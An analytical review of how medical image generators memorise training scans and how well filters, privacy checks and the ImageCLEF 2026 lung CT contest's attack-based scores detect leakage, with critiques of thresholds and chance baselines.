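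When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray training set from 5,000 to 20,000 images and kept the number of passes through it the same, the share of X-rays counted as memorised fell, but their number rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. If the false-match rates from the control apply here, about 190 of the 2,700 and 1,900 of the 3,500 were coincidences, and the number actually memorised fell.

Some detected copies are inexact. Two experts each examined 50 of the X-ray copies and rejected six. One judged 6 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other judged 13 to be. The rest lacked details such as small vessels. Of 25 copied heart volumes, one expert judged 16 to be exact and the other 22.

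Training on flipped and slightly rotated X-rays as well as the originals cut the memorised share from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the rate for unseen images. Longer training increased memorisation in every dataset. On the X-rays, the standard measure of image quality stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, but the number of memorised images kept rising.

A hospital can't rule out copying by avoiding diffusion models. Dar and colleagues conclude that latent diffusion models memorise more than other generators, and on X-rays, a GAN that made reasonable images produced no real copies. But on all three sets of 3D scans, a transformer that builds images piece by piece memorised a larger share of the training data than either diffusion model did, including 58% of the knee scans.

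### Detectors that flag the wrong scans

*RELICT* (2025) compares synthetic and real 3D scans by their voxels (3D pixels), by the features a pretrained medical network extracts from them, and by segmentations, which outline anatomical structures. Experts judged 45 of 50 synthetic head CTs and 5 of 50 synthetic MRI scans of brain arteries to be replicas of training scans.

The voxel and feature comparisons separated replicas from new scans perfectly on the head CTs, but no threshold did so on the artery scans. There, the segmentation comparison had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, which is the average of the share of replicas caught and the share of new scans cleared. Arteries fill little of such a scan, which may be why comparing their outlines helped. These scores are optimistic because they use the threshold that worked best on the same 50 images. The smaller group had only five images each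 time, so one error in that group changes the balanced accuracy by 0.1.

Researchers can get more cases for testing a detector by planting copies in a dataset. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of duplicates planted in three MRI datasets. Scardace and colleagues trained their brain-scan detector to predict the structural similarity two scans would have after alignment, so it can still recognise a copy that has been shifted or rotated. Planted copies may still be easier to find than the imperfect ones a generator makes.

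Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, tested a filter hospitals might use to remove risky images. The filter uses a network trained to recognise patients and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of similarities between training and validation images, as Dar and colleagues do. One version works on pixels and another on compressed images. Koeken and colleagues gave the filter real chest X-rays as if they were synthetic.

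| X-rays presented to the filter | Flagged, pixel version | Flagged, compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| New X-rays of patients in the training set | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| X-rays of patients outside the training set | 84.3% | 76.8% |

The bottom row shows that the filter flags most X-rays, whoever they belong to. A hospital that saw only the top row would conclude that the filter recognises its patients. The underlying network recognised patients with an AUC of 0.9993, but a filter gives each image thousands of chances to match someone. The same problem inflated the match counts for synthetic faces. Koeken and colleagues do not explain why a threshold meant to flag about 5% of unseen images flagged around 80%. Setting the threshold on a much smaller pool of images than the filter later searched would have this effect.

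They also entered training prompts into the generator to provoke near-copies. The filter traced 8,656 of the results to the right patient but let 775 of those through, including some that looked very like the originals. When they trained ten filters that differed only in their random starting point, all ten agreed on fewer than half of 100,000 synthetic images. (The paper gives two conflicting counts, but both are below half.)

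### Withholding images that single out one person

A fixed threshold treats a synthetic image that resembles one real person in the same way as an image that resembles fifty. Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, argue that the second kind identifies nobody. Their check, the Cone of Privacy, finds the distance δ from a synthetic image to its closest training image and releases the synthetic image only if

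**distance to the l-th closest training image ≤ (1 + r) × δ**

The distances below are invented, with l = 3 and r = 0.1.

| Synthetic eye | Distances to the three closest real images | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.200, 0.210, 0.215 | 0.220 | release |
| Near-copy | 0.050, 0.190, 0.210 | 0.055 | withhold |
| Unusual | 0.300, 0.360, 0.380 | 0.330 | withhold |

The check withholds the unusual eye because its closest real image is much closer than any other, even though the unusual eye is farther from every real image than the ordinary eye is.

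Uschmann and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,000 photographs from a collection covering 704 students, and report that the check detected more than 97% of privacy threats. One weakness is that the rule counts photographs, not people. The collection has three photographs of most eyes. If all three were in the training set and l were 3, a copy of that eye could pass because its three closest matches would be equally close, even though all three are of one person.

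The check also removed the most realistic images. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of synthetic and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The FID was 51.3 for the withheld images and 82.6 for the released ones. Some of this gap could be due to group size, because FID tends to be higher for smaller samples.

### Choosing 5,000 lung slices from 20,000

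The 2026 ImageCLEF contest let teams try such filters on lung CT. For one task, each team received 10,000 real slices, trained a generator, and submitted 5,000 synthetic slices along with the generator's weights. Regina and colleagues describe the Georgia Tech entry. Its flow-matching model learns which direction to move each pixel so that random noise turns gradually into a CT slice. The team's filter, called the Supervisor, then works in four steps:

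1. Generate 20,000 candidate slices.
2. Embed the candidates and the training slices with an autoencoder trained on real slices.
3. Give each candidate g a privacy score, **q(g) = 1 − max over training slices t of cos(g, t)**, where the cosine compares embeddings. A candidate with a similarity of 0.97 to its closest training slice scores 0.03, and one with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.20.
4. Select 5,000 candidates that have high scores and differ from each other.

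Taking the 5,000 highest scores could fill the release with near-identical oddities. The team therefore tried several selection methods, including a determinantal point process, which makes similar images unlikely to appear together. For two slices with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the standard form gives the pair a weight of

**q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)**

At equal privacy scores, a pair with a similarity of 0.3 is about nine times as likely to be selected as a pair with a similarity of 0.95.

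The team also tried two more elaborate distances that follow the shape of the training data. An early version of one encoder rejected every generated slice because it had learned to respond to faint noise in the empty corners of the images instead of to anatomy. This noise was about 20 times as strong in generated slices as in real ones, so the team masked the area outside the scanner's field of view.

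### Four attacks and one privacy score

Andrei and colleagues scored each entry with four attacks. The table shows the results for the Georgia Tech model trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), without a filter. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more leakage.

| Attack | Leakage score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy search | 1 − (average distance from synthetic slices to the closest training slice / the same for held-out slices) | 0.090 |
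| 2. Membership inference | 2 × AUC − 1 | 0.380 |
| 3. Patient re-identification | share of training patients who are the closest match for at least one synthetic slice | 0.993 |
| 4. Inversion | 2 × (1 − error in rebuilding training slices / error in rebuilding held-out slices) | 0.341 |

The privacy score is one minus the mean of the four:

**1 − (0.090 + 0.380 + 0.993 + 0.341) / 4 = 0.549**

Averaging the four attacks can hide a complete failure on one of them. An entry that revealed every member in Attack 2 but scored 0 on the other three would get 0.75, higher than any actual entry except one with unrealistic images. The average also combines attacks that require different levels of access. Attack 4 needs the generator's weights, so it doesn't apply to a hospital that publishes only images.

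The copy search is also fair only if the training and held-out sets are the same size, and Andrei and colleagues don't report how many held-out slices they used.

### What filtering and shorter training changed

The table compares unfiltered runs with runs that used the simplest encoder and a determinantal point process.

| Epochs | Filter | Attack 1 score | Attack 2 AUC | Attack 4 score | Privacy score | FID |
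|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | no | 0.146 | 0.796 | 0.837 | 0.358 | 0.34 |
| 300 | yes | 0.112 | 0.745 | 0.887 | 0.380 | 0.55 |
| 100 | no | 0.090 | 0.690 | 0.341 | 0.549 | 0.33 |
| 100 | yes | 0.084 | 0.676 | 0.625 | 0.492 | 0.26 |

Filtering lowered the copy score in all eight of the team's filtered runs and the membership score in seven. This is encouraging because the organisers measured distance with a different network from the team's. But the gains were modest. None of the four filters brought the 300-epoch model's AUC below 0.73, while the 100-epoch model had an AUC of 0.69 without a filter.

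Even the best filtered release helped an attacker tell which images were in the training set. The organisers' own entry, from a StyleGAN2 model, had the same AUC of 0.68, and the attack identified 22.5% of its training images at a 5% false positive rate.

The filter's effect on realism was inconsistent. It improved the FID of the 100-epoch model in this pair of runs, but every filter made the 300-epoch model's images worse.

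Shorter training apparently reduced leakage without reducing realism. Dar and colleagues likewise saw memorisation rise as training continued. Regina and colleagues caution that the two runs were not a controlled comparison, so something else may have contributed.

Andrei and colleagues list the 100-epoch model as the one trained with differential privacy, and credit that protection with the lower leakage. Regina and colleagues, who trained the model, report identical scores but attribute them to shorter training. They don't mention differential privacy in the generator, and suggest that a different design might make it possible in future. Their account is probably right, since they trained the model. If so, the fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.69 is not evidence that differential privacy worked, and the submitted images have no formal privacy guarantee.

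### Does 99% coverage mean that patients were re-identified?

Neither filtering nor shorter training affected the patient re-identification score, which stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 in all ten Georgia Tech runs. These scores are much less alarming when compared with what chance would produce, though Regina and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model had stored individual patients' anatomy.

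The scores correspond to whole numbers of the 149 training patients: 0.9732 means 145 patients, 0.9933 means 148 and 1.0000 means all of them. If the attack assigned the 5,000 synthetic slices to patients evenly at random, each patient would receive about 34, and the probability that a given patient received none would be

**(1 − 1/149)^5000 ≈ 0.000000000000002**

Real assignments are less even, but a patient with a tenth of the average share would still be missed only about 3.5% of the time. A generator that copied nobody could therefore easily score between 0.97 and 1.00.

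Andrei and colleagues compare coverage with the wrong chance level. They describe the 90.6% coverage of their StyleGAN2 entry as 135 times the chance rate of 0.67%. But 0.67%, or 1 in 149, is the probability that a single random slice is assigned to a particular patient. Coverage counts a patient if at least one of 5,000 slices is assigned to them, so the chance level is practically 100% when slices are spread evenly across patients.

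The organisers partly concede the point in their discussion, where they write that the attack may confuse patient identity with normal coverage of the anatomy in the training set, and note that the synthetic slices were spread broadly over the patients. That chance alone could explain the scores is an inference from the arithmetic, and the organisers have not tested it. It also doesn't show that the patients were safe, since a generator that had copied all 149 would get the same score.

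### What a held-out control would have to show

The overview states that all four attacks use held-out patients as a control, but the formula for patient re-identification includes none. The organisers could add 149 patients whom the generator never saw, with the same number of slices per patient as the 149 training patients, and match every synthetic slice to the closest of the 298 patients' average embeddings. If the generator had retained nothing about individuals, about half of the 5,000 synthetic slices should match training patients, whereas 4,000 matches would be evidence of leakage. To judge whether a smaller excess was due to chance, the organisers would have to shuffle the training and held-out labels by patient, not by slice, because hundreds of slices could match one patient with typical anatomy.

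*Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) applies a similar control to a nearest-neighbour attack. No patient has images in both the training and the held-out group, and the study uses known copies to confirm that the detector works. It also repeats the attack with releases that are half the size of the training set, the same size, and twice the size. However, its embedding networks were trained only on members, so they might represent members differently from other patients even if the generator did not. An encoder trained on neither group would be a better choice.

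The Georgia Tech team had no patient labels, so the 1,986 slices it kept out of training almost certainly came from the same patients as the slices it trained on and can't be used to measure patient-level leakage.

If the organisers counted all 10,000 slices they had supplied as members, those 1,986 unused slices made up about a fifth of the "members" in their attack, and the AUC for slices the generator did train on may be higher than reported. If the attack scored the unused slices as high as the training slices, the release would be revealing which patients were in the training set, whereas scores like those of other patients' slices would mean it was revealing which particular slices were used.

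Contestants also need controls when they test their own attacks. In the 2026 membership task, one team ignored the synthetic slices and trained a classifier only on the labelled real ones. The team reported a kappa of 0.91 during development but scored −0.04 on the official test. Andrei and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. If the team's development split put neighbouring slices of the same patients on both sides, the classifier could have recognised patients it had already seen without learning anything about the generator.

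### Why a filter cannot repair the weights

Filtering controls which images the hospital releases but doesn't change the generator. The inversion attack uses the generator directly, searching for the random input that makes it reproduce a given real slice as closely as possible. For the unfiltered 300-epoch model, the reconstruction error was about 42% lower for training slices than for held-out ones, compared with 17% lower for the 100-epoch model.

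Since filtering leaves the weights unchanged, this score should be the same for every run that used the same generator, but it ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 for the 300-epoch model and from 0.34 to 0.81 for the 100-epoch model. Regina and colleagues suspect that the filter's autoencoder, which they submitted with some runs, affected the result. Andrei and colleagues suggest that one selection method may have favoured slices that are easier to invert, but the attack rebuilds real slices and doesn't use the selected ones. Random variation in the search could also explain the differences.

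Whatever the cause, this variation changed the ranking. The filtered 100-epoch run in the table has a lower privacy score than the unfiltered one only because of Attack 4. The filtered run leaked slightly less on the copy, membership and re-identification scores.

In the contest's new task, contestants had to match 10,000 synthetic slices from a GAN to the random latent codes that had produced them, after training on another 10,000 matched pairs. This is easy to confuse with inverting real scans. One entry matched every slice correctly. Andrei and colleagues see direct privacy implications, but a code is only a list of random numbers, and recovering it reveals no patient unless the generator has memorised one.

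A hospital that relies on a filter therefore has to keep the model's weights private and screen every new batch. In Uschmann and colleagues' design, the fine-tuned model stays inside the hospital, which releases only approved images. The hospital should screen the finished images, because DCFace's developers filtered an earlier stage and real faces still got through. To share the generator itself, the hospital has to train a new one that memorises less.
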